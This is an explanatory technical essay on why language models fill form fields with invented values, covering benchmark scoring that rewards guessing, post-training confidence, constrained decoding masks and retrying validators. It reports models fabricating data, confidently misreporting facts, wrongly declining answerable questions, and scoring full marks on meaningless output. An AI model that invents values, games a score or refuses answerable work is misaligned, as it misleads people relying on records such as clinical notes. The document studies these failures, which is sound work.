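Experiments on other tasks have found that models make more errors when their context already contains some. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named a word at every turn and asked for the running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The score counted only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so a wrong starting total could not explain the decline. Larger models had the same problem,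 but recent models that write out their reasoning before answering did not. An extraction model that reasons first might therefore be less affected by earlier errors, although summing numbers over many turns differs from filling in a form.

Models can also adopt errors that they would be unlikely to make on their own. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports tests of seven open models on difficult multiple-choice science questions, with wrong answers already in the conversation. When the models chose wrongly, they repeated one of those answers more than 75% of the time, even though the researchers had picked the answers at random. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one. If form fields work the same way, an invented admission date could give the discharge date a large margin, and raising the temperature would then offer little protection. At a margin of 3, a model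 sampling at T = 1 still writes a value 95% of the time.

Recognizing a mistake doesn't always undo its effect. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examines cases where models correctly judged a draft answer to be wrong before producing their own. On Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, some Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they had without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it had without one. An instruction to check the earlier fields may therefore help some models more than others.

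Freeman and colleagues saw errors spread within a single output in a working system that analyzes building equipment and software incidents. When one model handled several parts of an analysis in one call, a mistake in an early part carried into later ones, producing a coherent but wrong incident report.

Sampling can start such a chain by accident, since the model continues from any unlikely token it draws. Greedy decoding avoids these accidents, but if the top token begins an invented admission date, the model generates every later field conditioned on that date. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, emphasizes that greedy decoding never changes a token it has written. Even if the model later writes null for the discharge date, the invented admission date stays in the record.

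## Why models prefer giving a value to leaving a field empty

A model's logits come from its training, so the reason a value gets a higher logit than null on an absent field must lie there. Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pretraining produces a base model that predicts the next token, and post-training teaches that model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Either stage can make an invented value more probable than null.

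Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example that resembles filling in a form field. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and added, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

### Errors that start in pretraining

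Their explanation compares writing a statement with judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can act as a judge: give it a statement, look up the probability it assigns, and accept the statement if that probability is above a threshold. A model that judges badly must also write errors. The later version of the work, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proves that

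$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- $V$ and $E$ are the sets of valid and erroneous statements that look plausible, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are their sizes.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the model's error rate as a judge ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half the test statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. The threshold is $1/|E|$.
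- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that they make up.

The proof treats the statements above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold adds at least $1/|E|$ to the model's error rate as a writer but at most half as much to its error rate as a judge, which gives the factor of 2. Below the threshold, the judge wrongly rejects valid statements. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does. The valid ones can receive at most $|V|/|E|$ in total, so the rest goes to errors.

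If a birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a model might give each of the 365 dates an equal chance. In the version of the theorem for questions, there are then 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. If the training distribution always gives a date for this question, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2 and $\delta$ is 0, so the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

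A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. This is consistent with the inequality, because such a model puts all its probability on an answer that the training distribution never gives here, which makes $\delta$ equal to 1 and the bound negative. But Kalai and colleagues show that whenever $\delta$ is above zero, rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's score on the pretraining objective. Pretraining therefore tends to remove the miscalibration that constant abstention requires, even when the training text contains no errors.

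"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proves that, for facts that follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Only part of this applies to extraction. The prompt in the theorem can include a document, and Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis covers systems that search for and retrieve text. Null is the only valid answer for the admission date in the clinic note, so a model that can't tell supported dates from unsupported ones will write some unsupported ones. But unlike a question about an unseen birthday, the clinic note contains everything needed to choose the right answer. A model that reads the note well could judge every candidate answer correctly, and the inequality would then require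 no errors. The result about facts that appear once doesn't apply, since the model doesn't have to remember the patient. The bound is also weak for a field with few options. If the only wrong answers are "yes" and "no", the term $|V|/|E|$ alone subtracts 1/2 from the bound.

Evidence in the prompt helps only if the model can use it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3, even though the word was in the prompt. They attribute this to tokens, since the model receives chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and counted correctly. Absent fields may instead be hard because a model can find a date in one sentence but has to consider the whole document to establish that there isn't one.

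### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline more often, but the usual tests give developers little reason to do that. Most score a correct answer as 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", as 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

A penalty for wrong answers can make declining a better choice than guessing. If a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$. That is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$.

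| Penalty L | Guess only if p is above | Expected score at p = 30% | Expected score at p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for an answer containing made-up facts.

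The choice of score can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each right answer earns one point and each error loses one, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

Extraction differs from these tests because null can be the correct answer. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the field being absent and 25% to its best candidate date. If the benchmark counts null as correct for absent fields, null has an expected score of 0.60 and the date 0.25, even with no penalty for errors. Guessing has the higher expected score only if the benchmark has few or no absent fields. So the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe would affect extraction mostly because models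 learn to guess on other tasks and carry the habit over, which the paper didn't test. Kalai and colleagues show that common scoring methods favor guessing, but they only argue that this leads developers to produce models that guess. GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, is a partial counterexample.

Instructions also affect this habit, though unevenly. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. Getting models to decline more often was harder. When Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scoring rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 for errors, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

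### How the decision forms inside a model

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the preference for answering directly. They studied ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), all using greedy decoding. For a prompt $x$, they define the commit–abstain margin as

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

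Here $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ just before the model starts writing. $A$ is a set of 17 tokens that open a refusal to answer, such as "Unknown", "Insufficient" and "Cannot", and $C$ contains every other token. This is the value–null margin with the 17 refusal tokens in place of null. Its sign matched whether the model answered or refused in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were responses that started as answers and then turned into refusals.

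On average, the margin favored answering for 27% of unanswerable questions. The ten models' results differ a lot between the three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Why a question is unanswerable | Unanswerable, but leaned toward answering | Answerable, but leaned toward declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | The supplied passage lacks the answer | 39% | 22% |
| KUQ | No definitive answer exists | 33% | 24% |
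| MuSiQue | One of the documents needed is missing | 10% | 42% |

SQuAD 2.0 is the closest to extraction because it pairs passages with plausible questions they don't answer. The rate of answering anyway ranged from 10% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 60% for Gemma 3 4B. On MuSiQue, the more common mistake was declining a question that the documents did answer. So these models often answer without enough evidence or decline when they have it. Their mistakes on SQuAD lean toward answering, but they don't prefer answering in general.

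The margin still helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. In a random pair of one each, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time. But greedy decoding produces an answer whenever the margin is above zero, even if it is lower than the margin for most answerable questions. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, large enough that sampling at T = 1 would rarely prevent an answer either.

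Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into contributions from the model's parts to find where it comes from. Such a model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a sublayer that transforms the result. Every part adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its logits from the final total. The margin is therefore approximately a sum of the parts' contributions, some of which favor answering and others declining.

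They then attached an adjustable gate to each of the most promising parts and tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the tuning twice, once with a pressure to open every gate and once with a pressure to close every gate. The parts whose gates resisted the pressure mattered to the decision, and they made up a median of 5.2% of each model's parts.

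The parts of a model that promote answering tend to come earlier. Contributions toward answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model declined an unanswerable question or wrongly answered it. When it declined, the total then dropped sharply. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell, but not below zero.

The best evidence that the late correction is weak comes from amplifying parts of the model. Strengthening the parts that promote answering up to threefold cut wrongful refusals from 32.0% to 21.0% and raised wrongful answers from 29.6% to 41.8%. Strengthening the parts that promote declining had the opposite effect, cutting wrongful answers to 19.7%. But at a hundredfold or a thousandfold, the parts that promote answering almost eliminated refusals, while the parts that promote declining never came close to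 eliminating wrongful answers.

The labels "answer-promoting" and "abstention" only roughly describe what the parts of a model do. The gating method labels a part by whether it contributes more on answerable or unanswerable questions, so a part that always pushes toward answering can be labeled "abstention" if it contributes more on the unanswerable ones. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the answer-promoting parts, the models answered more often, with 31.7% of cases flipping from declining to answering and 3.4% flipping the other way. Those parts seem to help a model distinguish the two kinds of question as well as push it to answer.

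All of these tasks involved answering questions in free text. When filling in a form, the model chooses between null and a value right after a field name, often with several filled fields before it. Nobody has yet shown that the same parts of the model control that choice.

### What post-training changes

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that post-training makes models much more confident in their wrong answers. They compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 trivia questions, using greedy decoding. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made 560 to 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 493.

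Chat formatting explains some of the increase. When a bare question replaced the chat format, confident errors by the post-trained Mistral-7B fell from 1,630 to 864, still well above the base model's 63. The comparison isn't exact, because the base model's prompt also included an instruction and two worked examples.

Huang and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3 to see which kind of training was responsible. Tülu 3 is built on Llama 3.1 8B, and its developers released the model from each stage of training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example answers. The next, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The last, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct.

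| Training completed | Confident errors | Confident correct answers, share of all questions | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 13.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

Confident correct answers also became more common at every stage, so part of the rise in confident errors comes from a general rise in confidence. But the share of confident answers that were wrong more than tripled. A second series, based on Mistral-7B, was less regular, with 186 confident errors in the base model, 13 after fine-tuning and 655 after DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the dip to the fine-tuned model's longer answers, in which ordinary words with many alternatives lower the average probability.

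They trace the effect of DPO to its objective, which always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, however wide the gap already is. Their training runs suggest that a normal amount of DPO does little harm to a model that has already been through post-training. One pass over the preference data raised Mistral-7B's confident errors from 1,615 to about 1,630. Eight passes raised them to 2,409, and capping the gap reduced that to 1,559.

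Greater confidence doesn't by itself explain why a model would output a value instead of null. In Tülu 3, the average gap between the two highest logits for the first token grew from 1.26 to 2.02 over the three training stages, about the same increase as lowering the base model's temperature from 1 to 0.62. Scaling all the gaps by the same factor, as a lower temperature does, wouldn't change the greedy output.

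The main experiment couldn't show a preference for answering over declining, since its prompts asked for "only the entity name". In a smaller test, models were told to answer "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. This instruction removed 74.8% of Qwen3-8B's confident errors, but the model kept only 65.2% of its correct answers. The instruction removed 7.8% of confident errors for Mistral-7B and 5.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect of including an escape value in the prompt may therefore vary greatly between models.

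Huang and colleagues also converted the state after each layer into a prediction to see when a model settles on its answer. In Mistral-7B, the leading tokens stayed nearly tied until about 85% of the way through the layers, when one pulled ahead. Nguyen and colleagues found that the push toward answering builds up earlier. A model may therefore be inclined to answer before it has settled on an answer, though the two studies used different models and measurements.

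For the resampling test, they took 1,000 confident errors from Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and generated ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Same invented answer, Mistral-7B | Same invented answer, Qwen3-8B | Correct answer, Mistral-7B | Correct answer, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
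| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

Raising the temperature mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. Checks that look for disagreement between samples also miss errors that repeat. But the test included only errors to which the model had given a very high probability, and such errors are bound to recur, so the rates don't measure how often a typical invented value would recur.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. An answer of three tokens with an average probability of 0.95 has an overall probability of about 86%, so sampling at T = 1 should repeat it far more often than the table shows. The paper describes the repetition rate as a share of errors in one place and a share of generations in another, so its meaning is unclear. The main result also differs between tables. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in one table (35-fold) and from 92 to 924 in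 another (10-fold). Every version of the five-model comparison shows a large rise, but its size is unreliable.

### When stored knowledge displaces the document

The trivia questions tested what models remember, without giving them a document. In extraction, the answer should come from the document, but the model's memory still influences the logits. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving Mistral-7B the correct evidence for questions it had confidently got wrong, either a Wikipedia passage or an entry from Wikidata, a database of facts. The model corrected 866 answers and still got 407 wrong, or 32%. They estimate that the change in prompt format accounted for 10.7 percentage points of the improvement.

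That figure is probably higher than the rate for ordinary documents, because the test used only questions on which the model was already confident and wrong. It also counts any wrong answer, so some of the 407 may be new mistakes in reading the evidence rather than repeats of the original answer. The evidence always contained the answer, so the test doesn't show how often a model fills a field from memory when the source has no competing value.

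Models' mistakes suggest what they recall in place of the right answer. In a sample of 500 confident errors, Huang and colleagues classed 44.2% as close neighbors of the right answer, such as giving Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré, who also wrote spy novels. Another 31.8% were more typical or prominent examples, such as giving Saskatoon, the largest city in Saskatchewan, instead of the capital, Regina. Both kinds of error would pass a check on the field's type.

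A model can also learn what a type of document usually contains and invent those details when they're missing. Schmidt and colleagues' review of data extraction for clinical studies describes models fine-tuned on reports of randomized controlled trials. When given reports of other kinds of study, these models invented details that a trial report would be expected to contain. Models without such fine-tuning also made up numbers of participants. The review lists missing information among the reported triggers. It covers publications up to 2024, so it doesn't show how often current models invent details.

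Fine-tuning can make a model prefer a value to null even if every training example is correct. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on letters of which 95% give an admission date. Before the model reads a new letter, the odds of a date over null are 19 to 1. If the outpatient wording of a clinic note shifts the odds toward null by a factor of ten, they are still 1.9 to 1 in favor of a date. If we treat all dates as a single option, greedy decoding will therefore write a date every time. If only 80% of the training letters had given a date, the odds would start at 4 to 1, the same wording would reduce them to 0.4 to 1, and the model would write null.

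## How required fields and enforced formats produce invented values

Training affects how much probability a model assigns to null relative to an invented value, but a schema can exclude null altogether. If the schema allows only a date in the admission field, software that enforces it will make the model output a date for the clinic note even when the model assigns null a much higher probability.

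### From a schema to a token mask

Constrained decoding adds a checking program to the loop that writes the record. Before the loop starts, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every legal output. At each step, the checker works out which tokens can come next. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the set of legal tokens after a text $x$ as

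$$c(x) = \{v \in V : xvy \in L \text{ for some } y\}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $L$ is the set of legal outputs and $y$ is any continuation. A token is legal if some complete legal output starts with the text so far followed by that token. The check covers the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3.

The checker returns a mask, which has a 1 for every legal token and a 0 for every illegal one, as Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*. The software sets the probability of every illegal token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula, which in the notation above is

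$$P_C(v \mid x) = \frac{P(v \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in c(x)]}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{u \in c(x)} P(u \mid x)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for legal tokens and 0 for others. $Z$ is the total probability the model assigns to legal tokens, and it can be very small.

Suppose the model reads the clinic note well and gives null a probability of 96%. As before, the numbers are made up and each option is a single token. The probabilities after masking depend on what the schema allows in the field:

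| Next token | Before masking | Date or null allowed | Any text allowed, but not null | Only a date allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `null` | 96% | 98.6% | 0% | 0% |
| `"unknown` | 2% | 0% | 58.8% | 0% |
| `"2025` | 1% | 1.0% | 29.4% | 71.4% |
| `"2024` | 0.4% | 0.4% | 11.8% | 28.6% |
| Tokens that are never legal here | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When only a date is legal, $Z$ is 0.014, and dividing by it raises the probability of `"2025` from 1% to 71%. Greedy decoding then writes `"2025` every time, although null was 96 times as probable before masking. Sampling also produces a date, because both remaining tokens begin one. The mask in effect sets the logit of null to minus infinity, so the value–null margin is infinite at any temperature.

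If the field accepts any text, the model can still write "unknown". Developers can't always tell whether a format is enforced. OpenAI lists email addresses among the text formats that its structured output feature supports, but in the OpenAI forum post *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer reports getting an invalid address in a field with that format.

The same developer gave GPT-5.2 an empty input and got back an invoice record full of made-up values, despite an instruction to leave the fields at their defaults. The problem did not recur when the developer called the model directly instead of through OpenAI's test page, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens. But OpenAI warns that its models always try to follow the schema and can hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema.

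### Why a legal null can still lose

An escape value is a legal output, such as null or "insufficient evidence", that lets a model decline to fill a field. It is easy to write a schema that appears to allow one but doesn't. OpenAI's example of an optional field is a temperature unit presented as one that can be null. Its type is string or null, but its enum contains only "F" and "C". The JSON Schema standard requires a value to satisfy both rules, so null is invalid.

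Masking can also steer a model away from a legal null. Suppose a document gives no admission date, the admission field accepts a date or null, and the model assigns 30% probability to null and 70% to an opening quotation mark. After the quotation mark, it would write "not recorded" 95% of the time and a date 5% of the time. Without a mask, sampling at T = 1 invents a date only 3.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.05). The mask allows the quotation mark because a date could follow it, but then blocks "not recorded", so the model has to write a date. Sampling at T = 1 now invents a date 70% of the time, and greedy decoding does so every time.

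Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, analyzed this distortion. They argue that the software should take the model's probabilities for complete outputs, discard the illegal outputs and rescale the rest. In the example, null has 0.30 and all the dates together have 0.035, so null would get 0.30/0.335, or about 90%. Producing this result one token at a time requires an extra weight for each token:

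$$Q(v \mid x) \propto P(v \mid x)\, g(xv)$$

The weight $g(xv)$ is the probability that the model, writing freely, would complete a legal output after that token. Park and colleagues call it expected future grammaticality. The weight is 1 for null and 0.05 for the quotation mark. Masking treats every weight above zero as if it were 1.

To demonstrate the effect, they asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and about 90% of its answers complied. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to write 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through a simpler version in which the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every position. Each of the 17 legal strings should then have a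 probability of 1/17, but masking illegal digits gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

Computing the exact weights is generally impractical, as *GrammarRL* (2026) notes, because it requires summing the probabilities of all legal continuations. Drawing complete outputs until one is legal also gives the right distribution, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees how many draws this takes. Park and colleagues improve their estimates of the weights with each new sample. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to predict the weights from the checker's internal state. Their best versions came about four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and took at most 1.25 times as long. They tested these versions on grammars for logical formulas and database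 queries, not on document extraction.

Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right, so a decoder can apply the constraint to the whole sequence at every step. Dang and Ermon (2026) do this in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, raising the greedy accuracy of the diffusion model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% on a function-calling test.

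Calculating the weights more accurately would produce null in the "not recorded" example. But if the schema accepts only a date, even the exact method would invent one, because no other output is allowed.

### The same question in prose and in a form

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how much the answer format matters by asking questions about inputs with the evidence removed. In the main set, a social media post comes with its number of likes and replies, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting. Thirteen models answered the same question about the same posts in three formats:

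- **Prose:** two to four sentences.
- **JSON with an escape:** every field accepts an escape value, "insufficient_evidence" for enums and null for text and lists.
- **JSON without an escape:** the model has to choose a sentiment from an enum, list a minimum number of themes and give a representative quote.

Usman defines two measures. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of outputs in the format without an escape that give concrete values for fields the input can't answer. The Escape Utilization Rate is one minus the fabrication rate in the format with an escape. A program scored the JSON outputs, and a language model judged the prose. A second judge from another model family agreed with the first 93% of the time.

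| Model | Fabrication in prose | JSON with an escape | JSON without an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
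| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. It fabricated in one of 40 trials when answering in prose, never when the format included an escape option, and every time when the format had none. Ten of the thirteen models fabricated 100% of the time without an escape option. Haiku avoided fabrication by breaking the format and writing a prose explanation in all 40 trials. Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials.

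The sentiment enum has no value meaning "unknown", so any output that follows the schema counts as a fabrication, which makes the 100% figures less surprising. The Coerced Fabrication Rate therefore mostly measures whether a model will break the format. The results with an escape option are more informative because a model can then follow the schema without inventing anything. GPT-5.5 always did so and Opus usually did, but the nine open models fabricated in 60% to 100% of trials.

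Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The evidence is strong for GPT-5.5 but weaker for the open models, because seven of the nine already fabricated at least 88% of the time when answering in prose. Sonnet fabricated slightly less in JSON than in prose.

The prompts in these trials asked for JSON, but nothing enforced it. Usman also ran five open models with constrained decoding, which made a prose refusal impossible. The models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape, and in 100% when the format allowed one. In 203 non-empty outputs, they never used the escape for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, but they used it 12 times for the level of controversy. Usman interprets this as the models declining the escape wherever taking it would leave them without an answer. A simpler explanation is that a value always scored higher than the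 escape in the first three fields, but not always in the fourth. The output counts can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that allowing an escape isn't enough to prevent fabrication.

Instructions helped little. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment but gave them a JSON format with no way to mark it as missing, and ran ten trials on each model. Four models fabricated values as often as before. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null in every field, which broke the schema and would have been blocked by constrained decoding.

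A second set of inputs was 20 customer support tickets that gave details such as the length of the call but noted that nobody had transcribed the audio. GPT-5.5 again fabricated values in 0% of trials when answering in prose, 0% when the schema had an escape option and 100% when it didn't. In the 20 trials without an escape option, it invented a sentiment such as "frustrated" every time, complaints in 3 trials and a customer quote in none. The quote field accepted any text, so the model could write "no quote available", but the sentiment field was an enum with no equivalent option.

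None of the three Claude models invented anything about the customers, even though Sonnet had invented reactions to the posts in 90% of trials. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage attributing made-up statements to one person more than it discourages generalizing about a crowd. This explanation is speculative, but the difference shows that a model's fabrication rate on one kind of document may not carry over to another.

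All the inputs are synthetic and in English, and they cover only two domains. Most results for the posts rest on 40 trials, so even 40 fabrications out of 40 give a 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100%. Usman reached the GPT and Claude models through their vendors' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that these would reduce the measured effect, but an instruction to follow formats strictly could increase it.

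### How much temperature could change

Usman doesn't report a temperature for any of the models, so PhantomFill can't be treated as a zero-temperature experiment. But when a model fabricates nearly every time, temperature can make little difference.

With constrained decoding and no escape, a closed field such as the sentiment enum must contain a value at every temperature. When there is an escape, the formula for the value–null margin gives a rough estimate of temperature's effect, with the escape in place of null. If a model fabricates in 40 of 40 trials, its true rate is probably at least 91%, so the margin divided by the temperature is at least 2.3. At that lower bound, doubling the temperature would halve the ratio to about 1.2, and the model would still write a value 76% of the time. Lowering the temperature would bring the rate closer to 100%. This estimate assumes the same margin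 for every post, but it suggests that no ordinary temperature setting would stop these models from fabricating. Temperature could matter more for Gemma 4 26B, which fabricated in 60% of trials with an escape.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) gives an example from greedy decoding. Llama 3.2 1B was asked to search the web and send an email. With constrained decoding, it produced both function calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The output still got full marks because the scoring checked only that each required parameter was present.

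### Accuracy when the answer exists

Researchers disagree about whether enforced formats make models less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models reasoned worse when they had to follow a format. But a test like this can change both the prompt, which asks for the format, and the decoder, which enforces it, so it may not show which one caused the drop.

*The Format Tax* (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Accuracy was 61.5% with free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it, so the loss came mostly from the request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to enforcement, under which Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3 percentage points but Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2. Both papers may be right for the models they tested. *Capacity, Not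 Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues tested eleven open models. They attribute most of the reported accuracy losses from constrained decoding to comparisons between different prompts and output formats. When they kept both the same, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. On a task that involves giving the last letters of four words, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 60.7% to 66.1% and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 86.8% to 89.9%. The most consistent gains came from ruling out answers that couldn't be right, such as those with the wrong number of letters.

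They also prove that enforcement can't lower expected accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning stay the same. The probability of the correct answer $Y^*$ becomes

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq P(Y^*)$$

because none of the $Z_t$, the shares of probability on legal tokens at each step, can exceed 1. The proof assumes that the correct answer is legal. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues note that this assumption can fail, and it does fail when the document gives no admission date and the schema requires one. The correct answer is then null, and its probability under the constraint is zero.

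Even when null is allowed, masking can increase fabrication without reducing accuracy. In the "not recorded" example, null has a probability of 30% with or without the mask, as the theorem predicts. The proof counts "not recorded" as wrong because it breaks the required format, so accuracy stays at 30% while the chance of an invented date rises from 3.5% to 70%. An invented date can harm someone relying on the record, whereas "not recorded" is a harmless formatting error.

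For fields that do have answers, most tests of extraction and related tasks favor enforcement or find little difference:

- Chavan found that it raised the content accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.777 to 0.991 with greedy decoding. Across the five small models tested, one common repair was turning prices written as text into numbers.
- *Lot Machine* (2026), which extracts entries from auction catalogs, reports a small but consistent improvement for most models. Its small local models couldn't produce valid JSON without enforcement.
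- *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) found almost no change for seven models. Two reasoning models did much worse when the schema applied to their entire response, including the reasoning, and one of them found no correct entities at all.
- Maninger and colleagues found that enforcement eliminated illegal arguments in code that calls web services, and on one set of tasks it more than doubled average correctness.

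A model can fill in fields correctly when the input contains the answers and still invent values whenever the answers are missing. In PhantomFill, GPT-5.5 filled in every required field correctly for all 20 support tickets that included a transcript. With the same schema and no transcript, it invented the customer's sentiment all 20 times.

### Validators that ask again

Many systems check the record after the model writes it and, if it fails, add the error message to the prompt and run the model again. OpenAI recommends such checks, with retries if necessary, for its older JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but not a particular schema. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) notes that developers need these checks even with constrained decoding, because JSON Schema can't express some rules, such as a requirement that two fields agree.

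Suppose the hospital's validator requires an admission date and the model correctly returns null. The validator rejects the record, and the next prompt includes an error message saying the field must contain a date. Greedy decoding would produce null again if the prompt were unchanged, but the error message changes the logits. If the date's logit margin over null moves from −2 to 1, the model will invent a date on the second attempt every time the hospital processes the note.

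With sampling, retries can produce invented values even if the error message doesn't change the logits. The loop accepts a date but rejects null, so each retry gives the model another chance to invent a date. If the model writes null 90% of the time and a date 10% of the time, four attempts will produce a date about 34% of the time.

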